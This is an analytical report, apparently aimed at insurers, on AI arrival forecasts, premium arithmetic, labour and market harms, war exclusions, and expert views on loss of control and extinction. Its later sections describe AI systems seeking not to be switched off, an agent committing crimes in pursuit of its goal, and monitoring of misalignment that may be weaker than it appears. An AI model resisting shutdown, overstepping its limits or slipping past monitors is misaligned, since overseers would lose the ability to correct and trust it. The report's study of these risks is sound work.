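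Lifland and colleagues extended the trend in several ways and got results ranging from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. The agreement among these results is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of the methods depend on METR's estimate or on figures that Anthropic shared about its own work, and could all be wrong together.

The speed of the revision matters as much as the date. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved one author's median date for an automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change and somewhat more confidence. Even the forecasters' most aggressive forecast in August gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one they inferred three months later. An insurer that used the August forecast to price a one-year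 policy would still have had nine months of cover to run when the forecasters abandoned that forecast.

Other forecasts that month pointed to an early date. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the AI Futures Project has gone slightly too far and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He also warns against any plan that works only if the decisive events happen in 2027.

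Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In a discussion that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. Allianz gives the same year, but for a much smaller event, the sale of a flexible AI system. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an explosion in AI capability would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put that chance above 50%.

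Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about whether software can improve itself without much new hardware. Better AI might find ways to do more research with the same computer chips, which would produce still better AI, and so on. Kokotajlo thinks that once AI can do all of the research, this loop will more likely than not speed up progress a great deal. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to give high odds to the loop going far before it stops. If Erdil is right, progress depends more on new data centres, which take time to build, so an insurer would have more time to react.

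These dates are for different events: the automation of AI research, AI that beats every expert, or the automation of all work. Mowshowitz lists other events that people mean by "timelines", including the first large effect on the physical world and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. An insurer would care most about the physical and financial effects, which the headline forecasts don't date.

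Differences in definition do not explain everything, however. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts about artificial general intelligence. It defined this as a system on sale that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Without that assumption, the chance by 2039 is about 20%.

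The AI Futures Project gives 35–65% odds that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028, even though this is a higher standard than beating nine professionals out of ten. The conditions about cost and sale could explain a few years of the gap, but not decades, so the two groups do disagree about the pace of progress. The panel answered half a year earlier, before METR's report, and recent experience favours faster forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that experts had expected slower progress than occurred, while the leaders of AI companies had been only a little too optimistic.

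### How much of strong AI exists already?

The ability to solve unfamiliar problems is the easiest part of Allianz's definition to check. Open problems in mathematics are a good test because their solutions can't be in a model's training data. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude, working with the mathematician Levent Alpoge, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. AI has gone well past the ordinary human level on this part of the definition.

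Flexibility in AI is harder to show. In the discussion Patel published, Kokotajlo said one limit of current AI systems is that they need far more examples than a person does to learn something new. Allianz used the same contrast in 2018 to distinguish weak AI from strong AI. Kokotajlo expects AI to overcome this limit fairly quickly once it can do all AI research.

Results in mathematics may also overstate the models' general ability. A computer can check a proof line by line, so a model can make thousands of failed attempts and only the successful one is shown. A medical opinion or a market analysis can't be checked this way, and most of the work that insurers cover is of this kind. AI is further behind in physical skills. For 2027, Erdil predicts that AI will control robots well enough to do simple tasks, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. The care robot in Allianz's 2018 example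 would need to do much more.

Strong AI in Allianz's sense has partly arrived, about 14 years earlier than expected, and the main thing still missing is flexibility. The leading models no longer fit the definition of weak AI either, since the same model can work on number theory, software and contracts. An underwriter who waits for strong AI before changing any policy will not get a clear signal. A contract that depended on its arrival would need an agreed way to decide whether it had arrived, such as the majority vote of a panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute used to decide whether general AI existed.

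### What a date does to a price

Suppose, for the sake of arithmetic, that strong AI does arrive all at once and that its chance of arriving is the same every year until it does. This is a simplification, because real forecasts rise and fall from year to year. If the median arrival is *m* years away, the chance of arrival within *n* years is:

P(*n*) = 1 − (1/2)^(*n*/*m*)

With *m* = 22, the number of years from 2018 to 2040, the chance is about 3% within one year and 27% within ten. So there is a noticeable risk from the first year, even when the date sounds remote.

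To see the effect on a price, imagine an income policy that pays $50,000 if AI takes the customer's job. Allianz thought in 2018 that insurers might come to sell cover like this. Assume that only strong AI could take the job, and that on arrival it would do so for one customer in five. The expected payment on arrival is then $10,000 per customer, and multiplying it by the chance of arrival gives the expected cost of the policy, before interest and expenses:

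| Median arrival | Matching date | Chance in one year | Chance in ten years | Cost of one-year policy | Cost of ten-year policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 years away | 2040, seen from 2018 | 3% | 27% | $310 | $2,700 |
| 14 years away | 2040, seen from 2026 | 5% | 39% | $480 | $3,900 |
| 2 years away | 2028, seen from 2026 | 29% | 97% | $2,930 | $9,690 |

When the median moves from 22 years to two, the cost of the one-year policy rises more than ninefold, but the insurer can charge the new price at the next renewal or stop selling the policy. The cost of the ten-year policy rises less than fourfold, but the insurer can't reprice or cancel the policies it has already sold. A policy sold in 2018 for $2,700 has two years of cover left in 2026. With a median two years away, the chance that strong AI arrives in that time is 50% and the expected payment is $5,000, nearly twice what the customer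 has paid. The same is true of every other ten-year policy the insurer sold that year.

Most business liability insurance differs from this ten-year promise. Strong AI that arrives in the seventh year can't cause new harm covered by an occurrence policy that ended in the first. It could still make harm from that first year more expensive, for example if lawyers used it to search years of product records for unnoticed defects.

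The assumption of a constant yearly chance is least believable in the bottom row of the table, where it leaves only a 3% chance that strong AI takes more than ten years. It can also understate the chance that strong AI arrives soon. Under this assumption, a median of 14 years implies about a 9% chance of arrival in the first two years. Erdil's median for full automation is also 14 years away, but he gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion within roughly two years.

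An insurer that thinks two forecasters are equally likely to be right should average their probabilities rather than their dates. Suppose their median dates for the arrival of strong AI are two and 14 years away. Their probabilities of arrival in the first year are 29% and 5%, which average to 17%. Averaging the medians gives eight years, which implies an 8% chance in the first year and makes a one-year policy look about half as risky as the insurer's own beliefs imply.

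## What economic, political and military harms do they expect?

To work out who would suffer a loss from strong AI, and not just when it will arrive, an analyst has to trace a chain of causes from what AI can do to someone's lost income, damaged property or lawsuit. The World Economic Forum traces several in "AI at large", a section of its *Global Risks Report 2026* that looks about ten years ahead. It presents many of them as worst cases and gives no probabilities. A long chain is less likely than any of its steps. If each of five steps has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a 17% chance, though an insurer can lose money well before the last step.

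### More output and fewer jobs

In the economic scenario, competition pushes companies to use AI to replace workers rather than help them, and governments hold back from regulating for fear of falling behind other countries. Output and unemployment rise together. New kinds of work may appear, but possibly much later than the losses. Most of the gains go to highly skilled workers and, if AI approaches general intelligence, to the owners of capital. People who have lost income spend less, which could cause a downturn. Governments then collect less tax when more people need support, and interest on their existing debts leaves them little room to borrow. The World Economic Forum calls the result a permanently "K-shaped" economy, in which some people's fortunes rise while others' fall.

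It may seem odd that an economy could produce more while its people buy less. Imagine one that produces 100 a year, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners of capital. The government taxes wages at 35% and capital income at 15%. Workers spend 90% of what is left and owners spend 30%. AI then raises output but cuts the workers' share to half:

| | Before AI | Output up 4% | Output up 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
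| Wages | 60 | 52 | 55 |
| Capital income | 40 | 52 | 55 |
| Household spending | 45.3 | 43.7 | 46.2 |
| Tax revenue | 27 | 26 | 27.5 |

Spending and tax revenue both fall with a 4% gain in output but rise with a 10% gain, although even then workers are worse off than before. So the chain depends on AI being good enough to replace people but not good enough to make the economy much richer. It also depends on what owners do with their savings, because investing them in new data centres can make up for the missing household spending.

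The loss of tax revenue is the easiest step to prevent. In the 4% case, raising the tax on capital income from 15% to 17% would recover all the lost revenue. This is politically hard for a government whose wealthy residents can move their money abroad, but it is economically possible.

The World Economic Forum expects the political reaction to be strongest when job losses reach managers and professionals, who have more influence and expect more security. It imagines a "white-collar rust belt" in cities that now depend on office work. Unemployment is modestly associated with depression and anxiety, even in countries with generous welfare. This matters to insurers because few policies cover job loss itself, but many disability policies pay when mental illness keeps someone from working.

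### What the labour data show so far

Forecasts differ on whether AI will create or eliminate jobs overall. The World Economic Forum cites one estimate that the world will gain 170 million jobs and lose 92 million by 2030. It also cites a warning that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs in the United States within five years and push unemployment to 10–20%.

Companies still attribute few layoffs to AI. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that economists at the bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 such layoffs in the United States between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The count includes only cuts that a company announced and attributed to AI, so it misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. It could also include cuts that would have happened anyway, since a chief executive may prefer to blame AI rather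 than weak sales. Using a model that doesn't rely on company announcements, Goldman estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June.

Announced job cuts also fluctuate too much to be a good measure of how many people AI is replacing. A separate count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas found 38,579 planned job cuts attributed to AI in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October, a 97% drop that does not reflect a similar decline in AI's ability to replace people.

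Comparing employment with its earlier trend gives a larger number. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a study by the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that funds retraining. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, but it would have about 33.4 million if white-collar employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. The researchers say most of the 1.5 million difference comes from people who were never hired, so it doesn't appear in counts of layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was also 3% to 8% lower than usual, while it hardly changed in the wider economy.

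The researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may explain part of the gap. AI probably explains less than half of it. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023. Goldman's figure of 11,000 jobs a month, applied to that whole period, would give a total of around 470,000. This is only a rough check, because the two studies cover different groups of workers. RAISE US has an interest in the answer because it exists to help workers whom AI displaces. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, according to Boak (2026) in *AI is plowing through the workplace*.

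Some evidence suggests that income is moving from workers to owners. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) studied 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 for the investment firm Apollo. They used records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude to identify the occupations most exposed to AI, then compared pay changes after 2023 in those occupations and less exposed ones. Real wage growth fell by 6.7% in the exposed group, with no detectable loss of jobs. The lowest-paid quarter of workers did worse than average, while top earners saw no significant effect. The estimated loss is $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. This supports the step in which owners gain at workers' expense, but suggests that it can happen without mass unemployment. It also suggests that the people harmed may be low-paid workers rather than the angry professionals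 of the white-collar rust belt.

Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, notes that evidence of higher productivity at work is still scarce. Most of AI's measurable effect on the economy so far comes from building the equipment it runs on. Lichtenberg reports that American investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, or 2.1% of GDP, and that construction jobs linked to data centres are 319,000 above trend. These jobs end when the buildings are finished. For now, AI is adding to demand through investment, whereas the chain predicts that it will reduce demand in later stages.

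That may change quickly in a recession. In October, Goldman forecast that AI could displace one worker in 11, and its economist Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically delayed layoffs due to automation until downturns (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If that pattern holds, two or three calm years are weak evidence that the eventual job losses will be small or gradual. It would also hurt insurers, because the job losses would coincide with falling markets and unpaid debts.

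### What if investors lose confidence?

Swiss Re Institute, the reinsurer's research arm, worries more about the AI investment boom itself. Global Reinsurance reports the institute's estimate that AI investment accounted for as much as half of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. A later Swiss Re report put the share at 40% for the first three quarters, according to Chief Investment Officer's *AI Infrastructure Boom Presents Risk, Opportunity for Insurers* (2026). An economy that relies this heavily on one kind of spending is vulnerable if the few companies that do most of it lose confidence.

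The institute's main scenario is a lasting 20% fall in the valuation multiple of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The multiple is a company's share price divided by its yearly earnings per share. If the multiple of a company that earns $5 a share falls from 25 to 20, its share price falls from $125 to $100, even though its earnings haven't changed. The estimated result of the scenario is a loss of at least $10 trillion in household wealth and a reduction of one to two percentage points or more in American demand (Gallin, 2026, *AI-driven disruption to reallocate rather than increase insurance demand*).

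These figures are consistent with each other. A 20% fall would cost households $10 trillion if it affected about $50 trillion of their shares. That is most of the shares they hold, so the scenario is a fall in the whole market, not only in AI companies. In an economy of about $33 trillion, the lost demand would be $330 billion to $660 billion. People would therefore spend three to seven cents less for each dollar of wealth they lost, which is believable. The fall itself is uncertain. Swiss Re Institute's *AI adoption is reshaping the risk landscape* (2026) considers a gradual, uneven repricing more likely than a sudden correction, as investors learn which companies gain from AI and which lose.

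The World Economic Forum describes several possible triggers for a fall in share prices. Cheaper competitors could undercut the companies that spent the most, or new chips could make their equipment obsolete. The build-out also relies increasingly on debt, including an estimated $1.5 trillion in new investment-grade bonds over five years. Job losses could also cause a fall, because pension savings flow automatically into index funds, which buy the largest companies' shares. If many people lose their jobs, they stop contributing and some withdraw their savings, so the funds have to sell shares.

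The political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group thinks AI will fall short of investors' hopes in the near term. *AI eats its users*, the eighth of its ten top risks for 2026, calls AI revolutionary but too unreliable for many tasks where mistakes are expensive. It adds that only about 10% of American companies used AI to produce goods and services. By December 2026 the official survey showed 25% of workplaces using it, although some of that increase came from a broader survey question. Global investment in AI was also on course to exceed $1 trillion for the year, though this does not show that investors will get their money back.

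One economic danger is that AI replaces too many workers, and another is that it earns too little. An insurer that holds shares in AI companies has some protection against the first, because those shares would probably gain value while its other investments lost value. The same shares would make the second danger worse for the insurer. The second danger could also lead to the first, because a crash could cause a recession in which companies finally make the layoffs they had postponed.

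### Which policies and investments would be hit?

Insurers can lose money through the claims they pay, the premiums they stop receiving and the investments they hold to pay future claims:

| Event | Claims likely to rise | Premiums likely to fall | Investments at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces many office workers | Disability, mortgage and other credit insurance | Workers' compensation, group life and health | Mortgages, office property, bonds of consumer lenders |
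| AI companies lose much of their value | Directors' liability, trade credit | Data-centre construction and engineering | Shares, bonds that financed data centres |
| AI systems make costly mistakes | Professional, product and directors' liability | Few, at first | Shares and bonds of the companies responsible |

An insurer can lose income even if it pays no extra claims. In the United States, the price of workers' compensation, which pays employees injured at work, depends on the employer's payroll. If a client replaces a tenth of its office staff with software, the insurer loses roughly a tenth of the premium for those staff. Gallin reports that Swiss Re Institute expects AI to produce "loser" industries with fewer workers and assets to insure, so that demand shifts between types of insurance rather than simply growing.

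In the near term, insurers profit from the data centre boom. Gallin cites a McKinsey scenario in which investment in data centres reaches $7 trillion by 2030, and each centre needs cover for construction, property and liability. The business is especially welcome now. Chief Investment Officer reports that Swiss Re expected growth in insurance premiums to slow from 3.9% in 2025 to 1.3% in 2026. But an insurer that covers a data centre's construction may also hold the bonds that paid for it, and may insure the builder's suppliers against unpaid bills through trade credit insurance. If the project's owner runs out of money, the insurer loses on the bonds, pays the suppliers and collects no more premiums from the site.

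The new liabilities that Swiss Re Institute describes are closer to ordinary insurance claims. Shareholders may sue directors who supervised an AI system badly, and clients may sue professionals who relied on a faulty or biased one. Companies may also claim for income lost in a digital outage that damaged nothing physical. The institute warns that such losses rarely fit neatly within one type of policy.

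### Fake evidence, persuasion and dependence

In 2018 Allianz had already named personalised propaganda and use by totalitarian regimes as the political dangers of strong AI. The World Economic Forum adds that people could also stop trusting genuine evidence. Once convincing fakes are common, a politician caught on video can call the recording fake, and voters cannot easily check. Courts and election officials would face the same difficulty, as would insurers, who depend on photographs, recordings and documents to settle claims.

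Fakes have already circulated around elections in the United States, Ireland, the Netherlands, Pakistan, Japan, India and Argentina, but it is much harder to show that they changed a result. The World Economic Forum cites research in which 87% of people in the United Kingdom were concerned about the effect of deepfakes on elections, though this doesn't measure whether deepfakes changed any votes. It argues that AI could have a larger effect in future because it can tailor messages to each person. A campaign could once write only a few versions of a leaflet, whereas a model can write one for every voter and adjust it after each reply.

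In this chain, job losses and mistrust lead to protests, and the government responds with surveillance, using AI to watch many more people than its police could follow. Repression may then deepen the mistrust and cause more unrest. The World Economic Forum gives this only a sentence or so, which seems too little for a danger that requires no further advance in AI.

In *AI eats its users*, Eurasia Group predicts that several leading AI companies, short of revenue and free of regulation, will try to make money from their users through business models that threaten social and political stability, as social media companies did before them. This harm could occur without foreign propaganda. The prediction is compatible with the Forum's assessment, because the Forum looks a decade ahead and Eurasia Group looks at a single year, but the two would lead an insurer to watch different things. An insurer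 can examine a client's business model before renewing a policy, and a harmed user can sue an identifiable company, whereas nobody can sue over a general loss of trust.

Countries may also come to depend on AI that others control. About 27% of working-age people in North America use AI, compared with 9% in sub-Saharan Africa, and the World Economic Forum notes that only a handful of AI data centres are in developing regions. A country that runs its hospitals, banks and tax office on a foreign model has little bargaining power if the supplier raises prices or its government cuts off access during a dispute. Wealthy countries have a milder version of this problem. Eurasia Group's *Top Risks of 2026* expects Europe to find it even harder to catch up with American and Chinese technology companies and to achieve digital independence. Countries that use little AI do avoid some of its risks.

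Insurance covers only parts of these political harms. Many property policies cover riot damage, and political risk insurance can compensate a foreign investor when a government seizes its assets or blocks it from taking money out of the country. A company that loses access to a foreign AI model would usually find it harder to claim, because standard business interruption cover requires physical damage. Damage to an election isn't insurable, because no policyholder can put a price on it and file a claim.

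### Military mistakes and cheaper weapons

A military AI system may mistake a civilian object for a threat because it meets conditions missing from its training data, or because an enemy has corrupted that data. The World Economic Forum warns that as armed forces use AI for intelligence, logistics and command, one such error can spread through a chain of decisions. Keeping a person in charge helps, but that person may see forged orders or fabricated battlefield footage, and may trust the machine too readily under pressure.

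Mistakes are most dangerous when the real event is rare. Suppose an early-warning system examines 10,000 launches, flights and sensor faults a year and wrongly classifies one in 1,000 as an attack. It produces ten false alarms a year, probably with no real attack among them. If officers fail to catch one false alarm in 1,000, the chance that at least one leads to a response each year is about 1%. If they have less time and miss one in 100, the chance rises to nearly 10%. The extra danger comes entirely from the lost time, since the software is equally accurate in both cases.

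The World Economic Forum fears a crisis in which one side's automated system misreads a missile test and responds, and the other side's system reacts to that response, all within seconds. Nobody would have time to catch the mistake, as the Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov did in September 1983 when he correctly judged that a satellite system's report of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. The Forum notes that countries are starting to use AI in some parts of nuclear command and communications, though this is still a long way from letting a machine decide to launch.

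Armed forces could avoid much of this risk by testing their systems for longer, but competition discourages them. For example, if two rivals can each deploy a new targeting system now or test it for two more years, either can gain an advantage by deploying while the other waits. Each therefore has a reason to deploy now, even though both would be safer if both waited. An agreement could solve the problem only if each side could check that the other was keeping to it, and the World Economic Forum doubts that adequate means of checking will exist in time. The argument leaves out the danger to an army when its own weapon fails in battle, which gives commanders their own reason to insist on testing.

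AI may also give small groups destructive abilities that only powerful states once had, by helping them with biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure. Drones are a precedent for how violence can spread when a weapon becomes cheap. Eurasia Group's *Top Risks 2026* (2026) reports that drone incidents worldwide rose from 6,000 in 2020 to 51,000 in 2024, and known deaths from 11,300 to more than 39,000. Rebels in Myanmar learned from online videos of the war in Ukraine. Armed groups in Colombia made over 80 drone attacks in 2025, up from fewer than 20 in 2024.

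Most of these drones still needed a skilled human operator, so the rise reflects cheap hardware more than AI. Eurasia Group expects AI to remove the need for pilots, which currently limits how many drones a group can use at once. Autonomous drones also need no live radio link, so jamming the signal would no longer stop them. Eurasia Group is sceptical about AI's commercial prospects, but it is at least as worried about this threat as the World Economic Forum is. Drones that miss half their targets may still be useful to an armed group that can afford many of them, while a bank could not use software with that error rate.

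### How war exclusions work

Insurers would pay for very little of this damage. Most property and liability policies exclude losses from war, including undeclared war, civil war and rebellion, because a war can destroy thousands of insured buildings at once.

War exclusions generally apply however the war began. If an automated system misreads a missile test and a factory is bombed as a result, the factory's owner has suffered a war loss, even though neither government wanted to fight. Common American policy wordings exclude the loss whatever else contributed to it, so the owner can't avoid the exclusion by arguing that faulty software was the real cause. The owner could try to sue the software's maker, but the maker's liability policy may also exclude war.

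Some companies buy war cover separately, mainly for ships, aircraft and property in unstable countries. Insurers can usually cancel war cover for ships and aircraft at a few days' notice, and it typically ends automatically if war breaks out between any two of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Russia and China. The cover is therefore useful in a regional conflict, but not in the great-power war that the World Economic Forum fears most.

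It is less clear what counts as "war" when nobody admits responsibility for an attack. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the American and British governments attributed to Russia's armed forces, cost the drug company Merck about $1.4 billion. Its property insurers contested the claim, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike action. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled against them because it read the exclusion as requiring some kind of military action. By then, Lloyd's had begun to require separate cyber policies to exclude the most serious state-backed attacks.

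AI could produce many more such disputes, because an autonomous drone with no pilot and no radio signal leaves fewer clues about who sent it. If a state sent it, the war exclusion may apply. If a criminal gang sent it, an ordinary property policy might pay. If a political group sent it, the claim may depend on whether the property owner bought terrorism cover. When a drone closes an airport without damaging anything, many businesses lose income but have no physical damage to claim for, whoever sent it.

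War exclusions may also explain why insurers write so little about military AI. Swiss Re Institute lists cyberattacks, fraud, biased algorithms, intellectual property disputes and business interruption among the new risks, but not war. Leaving war out is reasonable for a company deciding what to charge, but it isn't evidence of how likely or serious a war would be. Exclusions also don't protect an insurer's own investments. An insurer that owes nothing for a bombed factory may still lose money on bonds issued by the factory's owner.

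## Do they take loss of control and extinction seriously?

Analysts who write for governments discuss the loss of human control over AI, and sometimes human extinction, but those who write for companies mostly leave both out. WTW, one of the largest insurance brokers, has explained why it thinks analysts writing for companies should leave them out.

### WTW's case against p(doom)

AI researchers use "p(doom)" for a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to a catastrophe such as human extinction. In *Beyond p(doom)*, written for WTW, Galy, Daffron and Stanbrough (2026) say that such extreme scenarios "are of no value to boards" and distract from the real risks. They accept that p(doom) can start a useful conversation, but they do not think it helps anyone manage a risk.

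They object that p(doom) merges very different scenarios. A board would need different precautions against a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus than against an AI system that resists being switched off, and it can't tell from one percentage which to take. They also object that people often quote p(doom) without a shared time frame. If the yearly chance is constant, 10% over a century is about 1% over a decade, so two people who both say "10%" may disagree by a factor of ten about the risk over the next decade.

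The figures collected in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) have this problem:

| Person | Figure | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic researcher | More than 10% | Human extinction | Next decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20% | Human extinction | None given |
| Elon Musk | Up to 20% | Human extinction | None given |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |

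Of these estimates, Hubinger's is the only one that specifies both a clear event and a period, but it shows that a careful forecaster can do so. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also specifies both, counting an event as a catastrophe only if it kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. A clear definition makes estimates comparable, but a board still can't learn from it what to do now, so WTW's complaint about merged scenarios still applies.

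Galy and colleagues prefer to ask how AI fails. They sort the extreme scenarios into six failure modes, which they say companies already face today. The everyday examples in the last column are invented:

| Failure mode | What WTW includes | An everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control or misaligned AI | Goals that diverge from what people intended | A purchasing agent told to avoid shortages fills three warehouses |
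| Rapid uncontrolled growth | Capabilities that outrun oversight, including AI that improves itself | A bank extends a trial to every branch before checking the results |
| Harmful human use | Cyberattacks, disinformation, biological misuse, authoritarian surveillance | A fraudster clones a finance director's voice |
| AI-enabled social collapse | Economic shocks and failures across connected infrastructure | A faulty model stops a region's card payments for a day |
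| Accidental failures | Unexpected behaviour in high-stakes systems, cascading errors | A hospital's model misreads scans from a new machine |
| Multi-agent failures | Conflict or poor coordination between AI systems | Two pricing agents undercut each other until both sell at a loss |

Galy and colleagues include "instrumental convergence" under loss of control. This is the idea that systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as money, computing power and not being switched off, because these help with almost any goal.

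The list is useful for prompting risk managers to consider different risks, but its categories overlap. Allianz's investment agent, which committed crimes because nobody had told it not to, fits both loss of control and accidental failure. The mild and extreme versions of a risk also don't always have the same cause. A bank can reverse a decision to expand a trial too quickly, but the danger with AI that improves itself is that nobody may be able to reverse the process.

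Galy and colleagues conclude that AI fails catastrophically when human agency is "absent, weak or outpaced by adoption", not by default. They expect most losses to come from trusting a model's output too much, expanding its use too fast or letting human oversight weaken. That is probably right about next year's insurance claims, but it is less convincing as a general claim about AI, because the remedy depends on people noticing a problem and intervening, which they can no longer do if they have lost control. WTW also advises companies on managing AI, so it has a commercial interest in risks that good management can fix.

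### Losing control gradually

The World Economic Forum calls a loss of control to AI systems "the ultimate threat to societies" and thinks it could happen without a sudden leap in what AI can do. AI agents, robots and automated infrastructure could take over one human function after another over the next decade, until people have little influence over the economy, culture or government.

For example, a city might let an AI system schedule road repairs, then divide the repair budget, and later draft the planning rules. Officials can overrule the system at every stage, it never resists them, and no single decision is obviously wrong. But after ten years, the people who knew how to do the work have retired, the contractors' own systems depend on the AI system's schedules, and overruling it has become so expensive that nobody tries.

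Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher on RAND's study of global catastrophes, holds a similar view. At a RAND panel, he compared AI to climate change, as a possible "slow-moving catastrophe" in which incremental harms weaken institutions and people's agency. Such harm is a poor fit for insurance because it may not happen on a specific date or to a particular policyholder.

The World Economic Forum describes another, faster way people could lose control of AI. As AI agents do more of the research that produces new AI agents, the companies in charge may stop understanding how their systems work. The research also speeds up, leaving regulators less time to respond.

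The Forum gives this "ultimate threat" only a few short paragraphs and no probability. Its recommendations are mostly about retraining workers, public digital services and support for the unemployed. The most relevant one is for countries to agree on minimum safety standards, which the Forum says would take cooperation similar to that on nuclear and biological weapons.

### Estimates from studies of global catastrophes

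Some organisations mainly study disasters on this scale. In 2015 the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish non-profit, published a list of 12 risks to human civilisation that included AI alongside nuclear war, pandemics, asteroids and supervolcanoes. For most of them it estimated the chance of human extinction or a collapse without recovery over the next 100 years. It put the chance at 0.005% for nuclear war and 0 to 10% for AI, a range so wide that it suggests nobody knew. Even the top of that range is about 1% a decade, a tenth of Hubinger's figure.

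*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) is more cautious with numbers. This RAND study, written in response to the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, covers AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes, and estimates likelihoods only where feasible. Scientists can date and count the craters and ash deposits left by past asteroid impacts and eruptions, but AI has no such record. The chapter on AI therefore concentrates on how a catastrophe could happen. AI could make nuclear war, pandemics or environmental damage worse, disrupt the systems that societies depend on, or leave people without power over their own affairs. Willis and colleagues found that global catastrophic risk as a whole had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade.

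Treating AI as something that worsens other dangers is sensible, but it makes a separate probability for AI hard to define. If someone uses AI to design a virus, the deaths could count as AI deaths, pandemic deaths or both.

Extinction is also much harder to cause than catastrophe, as a RAND scientist argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. A disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would still leave 800,000 alive, and to cause extinction an AI system would have to find them. This is a good reason to consider extinction much less likely than catastrophe, but it offers little reassurance about the risk of catastrophe.

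In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, experts attributed about two thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI, assuming AI advances rapidly. That share doesn't show whether the total risk is large or small. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. Either the risks overlap heavily or the experts used "catastrophic" for events much milder than the ones RAND studied. WTW's warning about merged scenarios also applies here.

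### What AI developers' own staff believe

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed. He put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

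Hubinger said that current models posed little risk, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. He was worried about superintelligence that emerges when AI systems help to build ever more capable successors. His colleague Samuel Marks cited commercial pressure as one reason companies keep developing a technology that its developers think could cause extinction. Anthropic replied that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and supported a lawful, verifiable way for developers to slow down together.

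Some people dismissed Hubinger's post as marketing because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But he had expressed the same views ten months earlier in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), where he wrote that he thought most current models were quite well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. He had adapted that essay from a document for Anthropic's own staff, who were unlikely targets for marketing.

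A sincere estimate of extinction risk is not necessarily accurate, because nobody has a track record of forecasting extinctions. Axios notes that when people inside an AI company say "10%", they can mean that they are enormously uncertain about something unprecedented. An underwriter could not use that figure the way they would use a 10% chance of a flood.

There is better evidence about existing models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are unlikely to do catastrophic harm through misalignment. It gives three main reasons: the models probably lack strong abilities that they could use covertly, they are unlikely to have severe misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice, and monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage if a model did try to do serious harm. Anthropic had nevertheless raised its rating of this risk from "very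 low" to "low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this case for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also suggested that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

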